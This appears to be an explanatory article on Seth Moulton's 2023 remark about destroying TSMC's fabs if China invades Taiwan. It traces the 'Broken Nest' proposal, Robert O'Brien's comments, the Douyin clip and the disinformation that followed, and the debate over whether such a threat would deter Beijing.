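# Seth Moulton's 2023 remark about blowing up TSMC if China invades Taiwan

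## Taiwan's chip factories and the first proposals to destroy them, 2000 to early 2023

In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, told a conference that one idea being discussed for deterring a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was to warn Beijing that the United States would "blow up TSMC", the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. The Washington Times (2023) reported that legislators in Taipei were questioning the defense minister about it within a week. The Taiwanese broadcaster FTV News found that a clip spreading on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, left out Moulton's statement that he did not advocate the idea.

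In 2021, two American scholars published a version of the idea that Moulton later raised, and a former US national security adviser put forward a rather different version two months before Moulton's remark. Both grew out of an older argument about how Taiwan's chip factories affect its safety.

### TSMC and the silicon shield

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) began in 1987 in the science park at Hsinchu, where it still has its headquarters. It makes chips that other firms design. Chiang (2022), in *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company*, describes it as the pioneer of this "pure-play foundry" business. Customers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm outsource their production (Fortune, 2022). They send TSMC their designs, which it turns into circuits on silicon wafers in factories known as fabs.

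By Chiang's figures, TSMC held more than half of the world market for contract chipmaking and over 90 percent of advanced chip production in October 2022. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) estimates that Taiwan accounts for roughly a fifth of global semiconductor output but 90 to 92 percent of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which run artificial intelligence, phones and modern weapons.

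The foundry model explains much of that concentration. American firms kept designing leading chips while the share of the world's chips made in US fabs fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 13 percent in 2010, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. Many designers placed their orders with one manufacturer, which could spend the proceeds on the next generation of equipment. TSMC was investing over $30 billion a year and had no intention of moving its research or its most advanced production out of Taiwan, according to a separate Council on Foreign Relations piece.

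The most advanced fabs also need EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China has none. TweakTown's *TSMC's plan if China invades Taiwan involves secret remote kill switches* cites Bloomberg reporting that TSMC owns more than half of all the EUV machines built.

Destroying TSMC's fabs would destroy a large part of Taiwan's economy. Daily Maverick (2025) put the company's contribution in 2024 at 7.3 percent of GDP and 13.4 percent of exports.

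The argument that this industry protects the island goes back to Craig Addison, a journalist and former editor of the magazine *Electronic Business Asia*. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, Addison (2000) argued that the United States depended on Taiwan, which had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware. An attack on Acer, Quanta Computer or TSMC would therefore also hurt IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco, and would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in rich countries. Addison compared the situation to the Gulf War of 1991, which in his view the United States and its allies fought less for Kuwait's freedom than for its oil. He argued that the United States would have a similar motive to fight for Taiwan, and that China's president at the time, Jiang Zemin, a trained engineer and former minister of electronics, would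 understand this even if the generals did not.

In the 2000 article, Addison called American intervention "highly probable". Within months, in a longer version for the Taipei Times (2001), Addison called it "certain", arguing that executives such as Michael Dell, who had bought $4.5 billion of Taiwanese computer parts the year before, would press President George W. Bush to act. This prediction has not been tested.

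Later writers put more emphasis on China's own need for Taiwanese chips. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* describes a version of the argument in which this need deters Beijing, because an attack would be a disaster for the Chinese economy whatever the Americans did. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, made this argument in August 2022. In an interview reported by the Taipei Times (2022), he told CNN that an invasion would leave the fabs "non-operable" and that the turmoil would hurt both sides.

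In these accounts, the loss of the chips is a by-product of war, and nobody threatens to destroy anything. But the later version of the shield works only if an invader would lose the chips, and a fab that Chinese troops captured undamaged might look more like a gain than a loss. The proposals of 2021 to 2023 start from that worry.

### Preventing a war and denying the spoils

Deterrence theorists have long distinguished two ways to discourage an attack. Deterrence by denial means making the attack likely to fail, for example by putting enough missiles, mines and ships in the Taiwan Strait to stop an invasion fleet from crossing. Deterrence by punishment means threatening the attacker with enough harm that it would regret invading even if it captured the island.

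Threatening to destroy the fabs is a form of deterrence by punishment, and it can only work before an invasion. Beijing has to hear the threat and believe it, and if the threat succeeds, nobody destroys the fabs.

A second reason to destroy a fab is to keep China from using it once war has begun. A plan for this could stay secret until it was carried out, and it would succeed if the machines stopped working. David Sacks separated this aim from deterrence at the outset of his May 2023 critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, but much of the public discussion has confused the two. The scholars of 2021 wanted to deter an invasion, while the officials who followed them talked mostly about keeping the fabs out of China's hands.

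### "Broken Nest"

The scholars were Jared McKinney, who teaches strategy at the US Air Force's Air University, and Peter Harris, a political scientist at Colorado State University. Their article appeared in November 2021 in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College. McKinney has stressed that the article gave their own views, not those of the Air Force or the Defense Department.

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) begins with the United States' declining ability to block a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. President Truman could put the Seventh Fleet between China and Taiwan in 1950, and President Clinton could send two carrier groups in the 1990s, because China had no way to counter them. After the second episode, Beijing invested heavily in anti-ship missiles. By 2021, the paper judged, the Chinese military could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States fought. It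 cites a Chinese analyst with naval connections as saying that the invasion plan allowed 14 hours, against the 24 that American and Japanese forces would need to respond. This claim comes from one unnamed person, and the paper says only that if it is close to accurate, Beijing might be tempted to take Taiwan before others could intervene.

An American threat to fight was also losing force because a war between two nuclear powers could be ruinous even for the winner, which gave Chinese leaders grounds to doubt that Washington would start one. Relying on the threat was dangerous, because China might invade when its intelligence suggested that the Americans would stay out or lose. More ships and bases could not easily solve the problem, since China would build in reply and has the geographic advantage.

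So McKinney and Harris proposed that deterrence rely less on denial and more on punishment, by means other than an American war. Their paper's title comes from the Chinese proverb "Beneath a broken nest, how (can) there be any whole eggs?" They wanted Beijing to expect that taking Taiwan would achieve one national goal at the expense of others, above all economic growth and order at home.

The center of the package was the threat to TSMC, which the paper called "a targeted scorched-earth strategy". China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, and Samsung in South Korea, an American ally, was the only alternative to TSMC for cutting-edge designs. If TSMC's fabs stopped, Chinese high-tech industry would come to a halt in the middle of a major war, and the damage would last for years after the fighting.

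Once an invasion had begun, Taiwan would have strong reason not to carry out the threat, because doing so would ruin the country's best asset for no further deterrent gain. McKinney and Harris recognized that deterrence would fail if China suspected Taiwan would not follow through. They therefore proposed an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion was confirmed, leaving as little as possible to human decision. Taiwan's leaders would also declare beforehand that they would not let the industry fall to an adversary. In a podcast the following month, McKinney spoke of a device that would destroy the physical equipment in the foundries. He and Harris did not explain in the article how the mechanism would confirm an invasion or what would stop it from firing by mistake.

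Under the proposal, the United States and its allies would announce that they would give refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers, and would plan their rapid evacuation with Taipei. McKinney reasoned that a country can rebuild factories, given time, but needs skilled people to do it. The evacuation would thus deprive China of the people it needed to rebuild, while keeping their skills available to everybody else.

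Around this core the authors set a good many other penalties:

- Taiwan would buy mobile missiles, rockets and sea mines, and prepare its 23.5 million people for civil disobedience and perhaps guerrilla war.
- It would publish plans to strike chip plants on the mainland, including the Shanghai facility of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.
- The United States would prepare a ban on chip exports to China, with South Korea and other allies joining in.
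- Washington might signal that an invasion would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons.

"Broken Nest" states that none of these measures would be enough to deter an invasion alone. McKinney repeated this on the podcast about the semiconductor measures, saying they were not likely to deter an invasion by themselves. Readers who know the article only as the "blow up TSMC" paper have usually missed this.

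McKinney and Harris cited Sweden as a precedent. During the Second World War it threatened to wreck its own iron ore mines, a key source of material for the war industry, to help deter a Nazi attack. The parallel is close in one respect, since the potential invader was also the customer. But it does not show that such threats work, because Germany may have had other reasons for never invading Sweden. McKinney and Harris gave the example two sentences and one reference, a 1960 article by Gunnar Hägglöf, and presented the threat to the mines as one element in a wider Swedish strategy.

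Most retellings omit the other half of McKinney and Harris's proposal. The threat of punishment makes attacking less attractive, but a government also considers what it could lose by waiting, and they thought Beijing had more and more to lose. Taiwanese people were coming to see themselves as a separate nation, and Chinese hawks suspected Washington of encouraging them. If China's leaders concluded that waiting meant losing Taiwan for good, even severe penalties might not stop them. McKinney and Harris therefore wanted the United States to restate that Taiwan's status is undetermined, that it had no plans to support independence, and that it would not try to change the status quo by stealth, while remaining firmly opposed to the use of force. They recalled Mao Zedong telling Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want Taiwan back just then because it was "not wantable", and they aimed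 to keep it that way for roughly a decade.

Under the article's plan, Taiwan was to destroy the fabs. One sentence has "the United States and Taiwan" laying the plans together, which may have added to the confusion about who would act. But the authors were worried about Taipei's credibility, and they wanted Taiwan's leaders to make the declarations, with American support through sanctions and shelter for the engineers. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, later insisted that the United States was never to act on its own. The article supports this, because its strategy "hinges" on Washington doing nothing that China's leaders would take as an act of war, and American bombing of fabs that Chinese troops had just occupied would be hard to see as anything else.

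In the same essay, McKinney named Addison's silicon shield and Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels as inspirations. In the novels, humanity holds off an alien invasion by threatening to broadcast the location of both worlds to a hostile universe, which would doom them both.

### From a journal article to official talk

The Army War College listed the paper as the most downloaded *Parameters* article of 2021, according to Vumetric's *US Army journal's top paper from 2021 says Taiwan should destroy TSMC* (2022). By McKinney's account, the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government body that handles relations with the island, published a full-page refutation on its website on December 23, 2021. It drew on the *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper whose owners have large interests on the mainland. McKinney, who is a party to the dispute, considers the reply distortion and disinformation.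 However, the Chinese headline he cites gets the paper's central point right, describing American scholars as urging Taiwan's ruling party to destroy TSMC itself to prevent unification by force.

Robbins (2023) reports in *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* that the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab collected 2,900 suspicious items from Chinese actors or accounts, starting in December 2021. Many concerned TSMC, and one recurring claim was that the United States would blow it up. A September 2022 video with machine-read narration claimed that Janet Yellen, the US treasury secretary, had confirmed that Washington had announced the company's destruction. The Taiwan FactCheck Center (2022) found no such statement and traced the rumor to a misreading of personal opinions that scholars had published in a journal.

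On October 7, 2022, the day the fact-checkers updated their report, Bloomberg published a story that made the rumor much harder to dispel. It reported that the Biden administration had stepped up its planning for a Chinese assault on Taiwan after Russia invaded Ukraine, and that in the worst case the United States would consider evacuating TSMC's engineers.

The plans did not include destroying the fabs. Five days after its first story, Bloomberg restated its reporting in *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*, calling the war-gaming "purely hypothetical". Some former officials had urged Washington to tell China that the US would destroy TSMC's facilities if China occupied the island, it reported, but there were no current plans to consider this. Robbins quotes the first story as calling the scorched-earth idea "not something under consideration". Accounts differ on how many people favored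 it. Gizmodo's *Taiwan Official Explains With Extreme Calm* mentions one former Pentagon official, while Robbins refers to "former officials with Pentagon ties".

News coverage soon dropped these qualifications. In *Taiwan denies US has plan to evacuate chip engineers*, Chung wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that "some officials" had advocated the threat, omitting the word "former". Taiwan News reported that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate the engineers and destroy the plants. A month later, the *South China Morning Post* columnist Alex Lo, in *Computer chips are the new oil*, also described a White House plan to destroy TSMC's facilities, although officials had left that idea out of their planning.

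The idea had also changed as it passed from the scholars to the former officials. The United States would now make the threat and carry it out. Bloomberg gave two purposes for it, deterring China and keeping the plants out of Chinese hands, whereas McKinney and Harris had argued for it as a deterrent.

On October 12, Taiwanese legislators asked two senior officials about the reports. The defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said "There is no such plot" and added, according to the Taipei Times (2022), that none of the armed forces' war games had included an evacuation of TSMC engineers. Chiu could speak with less authority about any plans in Washington than about Taiwan's own exercises.

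An opposition legislator asked Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, whether the US military planned to destroy the plants. Chen declined to comment on the views of foreign media and argued that destroying the plants would be pointless. TSMC cannot make advanced chips without foreign equipment and parts, including ASML's machines, so foreign suppliers could halt production while leaving the plants intact. According to Bloomberg, Chen told the legislators that China might seize the golden hen but would get no golden eggs. Headlines called this a denial, but Chen denied only the need for such a plan. Chen also dismissed the American war games as "just scenarios".

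### O'Brien and the French fleet

Robert O'Brien, national security adviser to President Trump until January 2021, was the most senior American yet to speak publicly about the fabs. At a Richard Nixon Foundation event on November 10, 2022, he warned that if China took the factories intact, "which I don't think we would ever allow", it would have a stronger monopoly over chips than OPEC has over oil. Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers* treated his remark as support for the previous month's reports.

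In March 2023, O'Brien went further in an interview with the news site Semafor at a security forum in Doha, saying that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". O'Brien compared the situation to July 1940, when Britain attacked the French fleet to keep it out of German hands after France had surrendered, killing more than 1,000 French sailors. O'Brien recalled that Winston Churchill entered the House of Commons in tears after the hardest decision of the war and was applauded.

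Britain acted after France had already been invaded and defeated. It destroyed its friend's property, killing some of that friend's people, to keep the property from an enemy. Applied to Taiwan, the comparison implies that outsiders would destroy the fabs after the island had fallen, to keep them from China. That has little to do with the automatic device that McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to build and advertise to deter an invasion. Sacks nonetheless treated O'Brien as having revived their idea.

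O'Brien did not say whether any such plan existed. When asked if the plants would really be "gone", he answered, "I can't imagine they'd be intact." The headline of Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023) was therefore firmer than any single sentence in the interview, but it was a fair reading of the whole, given his reference to the French fleet. The interviewer guessed that O'Brien probably knew whether a plan existed, because he once had access to secrets, but this remains unconfirmed.

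The Semafor story came at an awkward time for Taipei. Chinese state media had been writing since February about an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". On March 21, eight days after the story, President Tsai Ing-wen gave O'Brien one of Taiwan's high decorations for services to relations with the United States, according to the Presidential Office. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that honoring such a person showed the ruling party had been "selling Taiwan away".

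Taiwanese officials said Semafor had twisted O'Brien's words into an American threat, according to a *Liberty Times* report quoted by Lin, a contributor to the fact-checking site Cofacts. They said O'Brien had stated only that the chip plants were unlikely to survive an invasion intact. They did not address his vow never to let the factories fall into Chinese hands.

O'Brien clarified the remark in Taipei on March 24, at the end of a five-day visit, telling reporters that China was the only country threatening to invade Taiwan and that America never would. FTV News' English and Chinese versions differ on whether O'Brien was predicting the loss of the factories or the departure of their engineers. In the English quotation printed in *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023), O'Brien says that "that great industry isn't going to survive a war with China",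 and then that "they" do not want to live under totalitarian rule. In the Chinese version, O'Brien explains that the remark was about the people in the industry, who would not stay on after a war. O'Brien does not retract the statement that the United States and its allies would never let China have the plants in either version.

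## What Moulton said in May 2023, and how Taiwan and China responded

The idea of destroying the fabs came up again on May 2, 2023, less than six weeks after O'Brien left Taipei, at an invitation-only panel on the rivalry between the United States and China. The panel was part of the annual Global Conference that the Milken Institute, a Californian think tank, held at a hotel in Beverly Hills. Sheryl WuDunn, co-founder of the firm FullSky Partners, moderated. The Milken Institute's *The United States and China* (2023) lists five speakers: Moulton; Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's top policy official under President Obama; Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee; Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University and the author of *Chip War*; and Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia who was then its ambassador in Washington.

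Moulton, a former Marine officer, sat on the House Armed Services Committee and the select committee on competition with China. He had visited Taiwan with a bipartisan delegation in October 2022. On September 1, 2026, he lost the Democratic Senate primary to the incumbent, Ed Markey, by 64.9 percent to 35.1 percent with nearly all the ballots counted, as Lee (2026) reported in *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger Challenger in Democratic Primary*.

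### The exchange on stage

WuDunn asked Moulton how the United States could use its semiconductor policy to deter China. The Taipei Times quoted his answer from the full video of the event. He said one of "the interesting ideas that's floated out there for deterrence" was "making it very clear" to Beijing that, if it invaded Taiwan, "we're gonna blow up TSMC". He said he was offering it as an example, "not because that's necessarily the best strategy", and added that the Taiwanese "really don't like this idea".

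Moulton seems to have used the threat to TSMC to illustrate how a measure meant to deter Beijing can do damage elsewhere. In a Chinese transcription that a volunteer posted on the fact-checking site Cofacts, he goes on to say that anyone working out such a strategy has to consider its second- and third-order effects, and he wonders aloud whether American policy is helping China build its own chip industry.

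Flournoy treated it as a proposal anyway. "This is a terrible idea," she told him. She said destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion within the first year and halt manufacturing around the world. Moulton answered twice that he was "not promoting the idea", and said he was describing things that were "actually actively being debated among US policymakers".

He then responded to her objection by saying that the United States could "face the same level of economic consequences" if China took over TSMC, whether by invading or by absorbing Taiwan as it had Hong Kong. This was a partial defense of the idea he had just disowned, because if the United States would lose the chips either way, destroying the fabs would cost it less than Flournoy's figure suggests. It also shifted the purpose from deterring an invasion to keeping the fabs from China, which was O'Brien's purpose when he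 brought up the French fleet.

Moulton made a separate argument about the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States. McCaul, who had introduced the original bill, told the panel that it aimed to move as much of the supply chain as possible out of Taiwan and into the United States or allied countries. With so much advanced capacity on the island, he said, "the clock is ticking", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Discusses Great Power Competition, Competing with China During Milken Institute Panel* (2023).

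Moulton worried that the policy might end up signaling to Beijing that Washington no longer depended on Taiwan for chips. China would then conclude that the Americans were "not going to bother to defend Taiwan", he said, and war would become more likely. The quotation comes from FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023), which also reports him saying that the United States could stop an invasion and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

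Moulton's onshoring argument is essentially Addison's silicon shield argument from a US perspective. It is also close to what Taiwanese critics of TSMC's new plant in Arizona were saying at the time, though his remark about blowing up TSMC would soon offend them.

### One sentence, several versions

Within days, news outlets had published several versions of Moulton's sentence about TSMC, which differed over whether he was reporting a threat or recommending one. On May 8, Taiwan News quoted him as saying "the U.S. should make it very clear to the Chinese". Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing* repeated the quotation word for word. The Washington Times quoted Moulton as describing an idea "that is floated for deterrence", but its summary a few paragraphs earlier said he had suggested that the Pentagon should consider bombing the company.

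Moulton probably said "floated". The Taipei Times took its wording from the video, The Washington Times has almost the same words, and the Chinese transcription matches both. Taiwan News seems to have turned a description into a recommendation, although it put the conference video below its article, where readers could check the quote.

Moulton did not say that the United States should threaten TSMC. He did call the idea interesting, and at first he criticized it only mildly, as "not necessarily the best strategy." He became firmer only after Flournoy objected. According to Cofacts, his office later told the Taiwanese fact-checking site MyGoPen that he had neither suggested nor supported the bombing. MyGoPen rated the news reports as easily misunderstood because they lacked context, a milder rating than false.

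Moulton's claim that policymakers were actively debating the threat is harder to assess. He named none of them, and the only advocates Bloomberg had found seven months earlier were former officials. But a member of the Armed Services Committee might well hear of discussions that reporters do not. The claim appears only in the fuller versions of his remarks, though for a Taiwanese listener it may have been the most alarming thing he said that afternoon.

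### From Douyin to the legislature

The remark attracted wide attention on Saturday, May 6, when a current affairs program on China's Southeast Television posted a clip titled "Bomb TSMC to contain the mainland" to its official Douyin account. According to the Taipei Times, the clip starts in the middle of Moulton's sentence, at "very clear to the Chinese", cutting the words that presented the threat as somebody else's idea. It keeps his statement that this was not necessarily the best strategy, but omits his reply to Flournoy that he was not promoting the idea.

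The clip reached Twitter the same day. One of the people who shared it was Carl Zha, whom the Taiwan-based writer Brian Hioe, in *Bad Taiwan Takes*, calls a "tankie", slang for an apologist for communist governments. Elbridge Colby, a former Trump administration official, retweeted Zha's post and expressed approval of the proposal, which Moulton said he was not promoting.

Before a legislative session in Taipei on May 8, reporters asked the defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, about the remark. Chiu said that anyone who wanted to bomb a facility in Taiwan, even for defensive purposes, had gone beyond the norms of defense. He said the armed forces had a duty to protect the island's people, materials and strategic resources, and would not tolerate others wanting to "bomb this or that".

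Chiu rejected the act itself, whoever proposed it and for whatever reason, but did not dispute the quotation in his reported remarks. Robbins later wrote that Chiu had denied any such thing could happen, but Chiu made no such prediction. He also did not describe Taiwanese forces fighting American ones, although the Tom's Hardware headline implied that he had. Hioe thought such fighting did follow, writing that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war and that Taiwan would resist it militarily. He complained that remarks like Moulton's rest on the assumption that Taiwan would go along with anything the United States does.

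Legislators were also worried that Monday about comments by the American investor Warren Buffett. Over the weekend he had told his shareholders that TSMC was a marvelous company but that he did not like its location. He had already sold most of a $4 billion stake in it. Lin Chuan-neng of the economics ministry told the hearing that the government would do its utmost to let the world know Taiwan was "stable and safe".

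Unlike Chiu, Premier Chen Chien-jen disputed the reporting on May 9. He said that Chinese state media run accounts on Douyin and that someone had edited the video to take the remarks out of context, so journalists should check the facts before repeating them. Liu Shih-fang, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), called the message a "cognitive warfare campaign", the usual Taiwanese term for Chinese attempts to manipulate public opinion.

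Hung Mong-kai, of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), which favors closer ties with Beijing, asked why anyone would destroy TSMC if a conflict broke out. He said the idea made owning a precious jade sound like a crime, alluding to a Chinese saying about people who suffer for possessing something others want. FTV News reported in its Chinese text that legislators of both parties agreed the clip distorted Moulton's meaning, but its quotes from Hung don't include that complaint. Like Chiu, he was objecting to the idea of destroying TSMC.

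By May 10 the government had adopted the premier's line. The foreign minister, Joseph Wu, said some media had used the remark to suggest that many Americans supported bombing TSMC, and had fallen prey to Chinese cognitive warfare. Wu visibly lost patience as reporters kept asking about the remark, according to a Mirror Weekly story preserved on Cofacts.

Some people objected to the government's answer. In a message archived by Cofacts, one critic accused the premier and Wu of treating Taiwanese people like three-year-olds, and asked whether the footage of a public seminar and the American news reports were Chinese cognitive warfare too. A meme showed Moulton asking how he had become Chinese when he had only offered to bomb TSMC for Taiwan. Both overstated what he had said, but they pointed to a real weakness in the government's answer, since an American congressman had said the words on camera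 in California.

In a May 11 exclusive with Taiwan's state news agency, Moulton himself said the Chinese Communist Party had clipped his comments and spread them to undermine the partnership between the United States and Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, 2023). He said he had been discussing how to convey to Beijing "the enormous costs they would incur" by invading. His complaint is partly fair. The editors had cut the opening of his sentence and his later denial, but the threat was in his own words, and they left in a qualification he had made.

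### The "plan for the destruction of Taiwan"

The clip fit a story that Chinese state media had been telling since February and that had begun as a joke. On February 15, 2023, Garland Nixon, a radio host in Washington whose station carried Russian state programming, tweeted as "breaking news" that President Biden, asked if there could be a greater disaster than Ukraine, had replied, "wait until you see our plan for the destruction of Taiwan." VOA's *No Joke* found that the tweet was one of a series of 46 satirical tweets with the same opening.

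On February 21, former KMT legislator Alex Tsai translated it on the Chinese social media platform Weibo, attributing it to a "prominent radio show host". Chinese state media accounts picked it up the next day, and one of their hashtags drew 150 million views. US Assistant Secretary of State Daniel Kritenbrink said the report was untrue. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin still demanded "a clear explanation" from Washington, and Assistant Foreign Minister Hua Chunying retweeted Nixon.

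Unlike the joke, Moulton's remark came from a real American legislator and was on video. On May 10 the state newspaper China Daily ran a column by Zhang (2023), *Taiwan only a dispensable tool for Uncle Sam*, which presented Moulton as saying outright that "China needs to know" the United States would blow up TSMC. Zhang left out Moulton's disclaimers and added that he "seemed not to care one bit" about a $2 trillion loss. But Moulton had answered Flournoy by arguing that a Chinese takeover could be just as costly for the United States.

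A week later Ma Xiaoguang, spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, said remarks by American politicians showed they intended to "destroy Taiwan" under the guise of supporting it. He quoted unnamed Taiwanese internet users who said no country wanted to destroy Taiwan more than the United States did. The state news agency's report, carried in China Daily's *Spokesperson* (2023), mentions neither Moulton nor TSMC.

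The TSMC part of the story predated Nixon's tweet. Doublethink Lab found messages in April 2022 claiming that the United States was "hollowing out TSMC". After Bloomberg's October report, it found a new batch claiming that the DPP was selling TSMC to the Americans. Robbins notes that legislators discussed these claims during the campaign for the November 2022 local elections. The DPP did badly in those elections, though he acknowledges that the reasons may have been unrelated.

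Robbins describes the method as fitting "half-truths and lies around a core of plausible, verifiable information", and he counts Moulton among the people the campaign dragged in. This somewhat overstates the campaign's role, since Moulton had volunteered the core sentence to an audience and the campaign removed some of its context. Likewise, The Diplomat's *US Bioweapons Story Reignites Concerns About Disinformation in Taiwan* (2023) traced the reports that America would destroy TSMC to statements by US politicians and former defense officials, while calling the supposed secret plan to destroy Taiwan a fake.

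### Anger that needed no disinformation

Several of the objections apply to both the clip and the full recording. Chiu's does, because any country's armed forces would refuse to let a friendly country bomb its factories. Flournoy's does too, since she was on stage with Moulton when he spoke. Moulton had also said that the Taiwanese disliked the idea, before anyone in China edited the recording. The most misleading English version of his remark, which used "should", came from a Taiwanese news site.

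The remark also fit an existing belief that the United States is using Taiwan and will drop it when convenient, which Taiwanese commentators call *yi mei lun*, or "America skepticism". Dotson (2023), in *Chinese Information Operations against Taiwan*, traces some of this belief to the island's isolation and to 1979, when Washington switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing. He also thinks Beijing promotes it heavily, whatever its origin, partly through the Want Want group, the snack and media company that owns the *China Times*. The group reportedly took nearly $500 million in Chinese subsidies between 2007 and 2018. Hioe saw KMT-leaning media seize on Moulton's remark in particular.

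The Taiwanese research group IORG tried to separate the two sources. It examined 84 narratives about American untrustworthiness from the previous three years and found that Taiwanese actors had created 44, while actors linked to Beijing had helped amplify 70, the Taipei Times reported in September 2023. In IORG's dataset, the claim that America would destroy TSMC in a war first appears in January 2022, from the Taiwanese writer Hwang Kwang-kuo. A later version, in which the Americans take out the engineers and destroy Taiwan as a whole, first appears in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Doublethink Lab's collection of suspicious items begins a month before Hwang's claim, so who first said it remains unclear.

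We can't tell from these counts how much of the anger was spontaneous. IORG counted each narrative once, however many people saw it. The Taiwanese creators it counted also include partisans such as Alex Tsai, who brought Nixon's joke to Weibo, and a story he started is little evidence of what ordinary people feared. Still, the figures are consistent with what happened in May, when Chinese outlets mostly amplified a quarrel that Moulton had started and Taiwanese politicians had their own reasons to join.

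The remark may not have changed many votes. Albert Shihyi Chiu, a political scientist at Tunghai University, expected doubts about America to do little for China-leaning candidates in the January 2024 presidential election, because far more Taiwanese distrusted China than distrusted America.

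## Would the threat deter an invasion? The arguments of 2021 to 2024

Flournoy's complaint about the cost to the world economy was one of several objections critics had raised since "Broken Nest" appeared in 2021. David Sacks collected most of the others in a Council on Foreign Relations article on May 9, 2023, a week after the panel in Beverly Hills. McKinney answered the critics at length twice, first with his co-author in an Army War College monograph, *Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris 2024), and then alone in an essay that December. By then his own case for the threat had also changed.

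### Do chips matter enough to Beijing?

China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there. Sacks thought it would want the island just as much "if Taiwan were a poor, agrarian society". A government that chose war would already have accepted the economic costs, so it would neither invade to capture TSMC nor be deterred by the prospect of finding it in ruins. Hioe agreed and listed nationalism and sea power as the real motives, though he recalled that the Communist Party had at times been willing to accept an independent Taiwan.

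Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau made a historical version of the argument in 2022 (*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, The National Interest), pointing out that China used force in the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, when Taiwan had no chip industry. But the fighting in both was over small islands near the Chinese coast, so the crises are weak evidence of what would stop a full invasion.

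McKinney answers that a constant motive cannot explain why China has not invaded. In McKinney's account, China has had more to lose than to gain from an invasion for 75 years, and the chip industry has been part of that balance for the past 25. Harris had made a related point in March 2022, in a podcast debate on which McKinney also appeared. Harris said the two had never claimed that China wanted Taiwan for its fabs, only that China had come to depend on them, which gave Taiwan something to withhold.

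Their opponent that day was Eric Chan, a strategist at US Air Force headquarters who also wrote a reply in *Parameters*. Chan accepted that economic losses matter but thought this one too small to deter an invasion. He said Xi Jinping had knowingly damaged China's economy with his crackdowns on Hong Kong, technology companies and private education. He also argued that a long war would threaten China's food and fuel, which matter more than chips, and that Beijing had already allowed for much of the economic cost. McKinney replied that the Party justifies its rule by promising prosperity as well as unification, and could not deliver prosperity without chips. He said Chinese suppliers met only 10 percent of the country's demand for them. He and Harris gave 6 percent in "Broken Nest" and 16 percent in *Deterrence Gap*, probably because their sources count different things, but all three figures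 are low.

Roger Cliff, a specialist on the Chinese military at the Army War College, reviewed the dispute between Chan and McKinney and Harris in the next episode. He agreed with Chan about the size of the threat. China exported more than $600 billion a year to the United States and Japan alone, and would probably lose that trade in a war with them, so the extra loss from wrecked chip plants would be relatively minor. He still thought the proposal deserved serious consideration, because anything that makes using force more harmful to the attacker helps deter it. Cliff doubted that an outsider could work out how much loss Beijing would accept for unification. China already had most of the material benefits of unification through trade and travel, and the remaining benefits were mostly symbolic.

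McKinney cites two writers as evidence that influential people in China think about TSMC in these terms. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist of a think tank under China's top economic planning agency, said that if the West imposed sanctions on China as destructive as those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan and "seize TSMC". According to McKinney and Harris, the government censored the remark. Chen Feng, a popular columnist, called Taiwan's chip industry a springboard that could get China out of the middle-income trap, in which countries stop catching up with rich ones. McKinney concedes that the two examples may not settle the matter. Both writers describe the fabs as something China would gain, and Chen Wenling would seize them only in response to sanctions. Neither statement shows that the loss of the fabs would deter China from invading.

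The idea of the fabs as a prize matters more in the later version of McKinney and Harris's argument. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. McKinney and Harris considered this a mistake for deterrence, because a country that can no longer buy TSMC's best chips has less to lose if the company is destroyed. "Soon, nothing will be left to take away," they wrote. They also argued that a country that can neither make nor buy advanced chips has more reason to seize the plants, so the silicon shield had become a "Silicon Magnet".

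They still did not call chips the main reason China wants Taiwan. But in 2021 they proposed threatening China's supply of chips, while by 2024 the threat was mostly to destroy fabs that China could otherwise capture. Sacks's objection therefore applies more strongly to the later version, since it depends on Beijing wanting to capture the fabs.

### The damage to everyone else

Collins and Erickson (2024) suggest a higher cost than Flournoy's figure of $2 trillion in the first year. They write in *Annexation of Taiwan* that a major chip disruption after a forced annexation could cost the world economy as much as the Second World War or more. McKinney quotes their warning, in a note, that destroying the fabs would "lock in the worst-case outcome even more deeply". Mendis and Yau, in The National Interest, thought Taiwan would suffer more than China, because it would lose its main industry and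 the chips it needed to build missiles during the war. They pointed out that the plan held Taiwan's own assets hostage, whereas deterrence normally threatens the enemy's.

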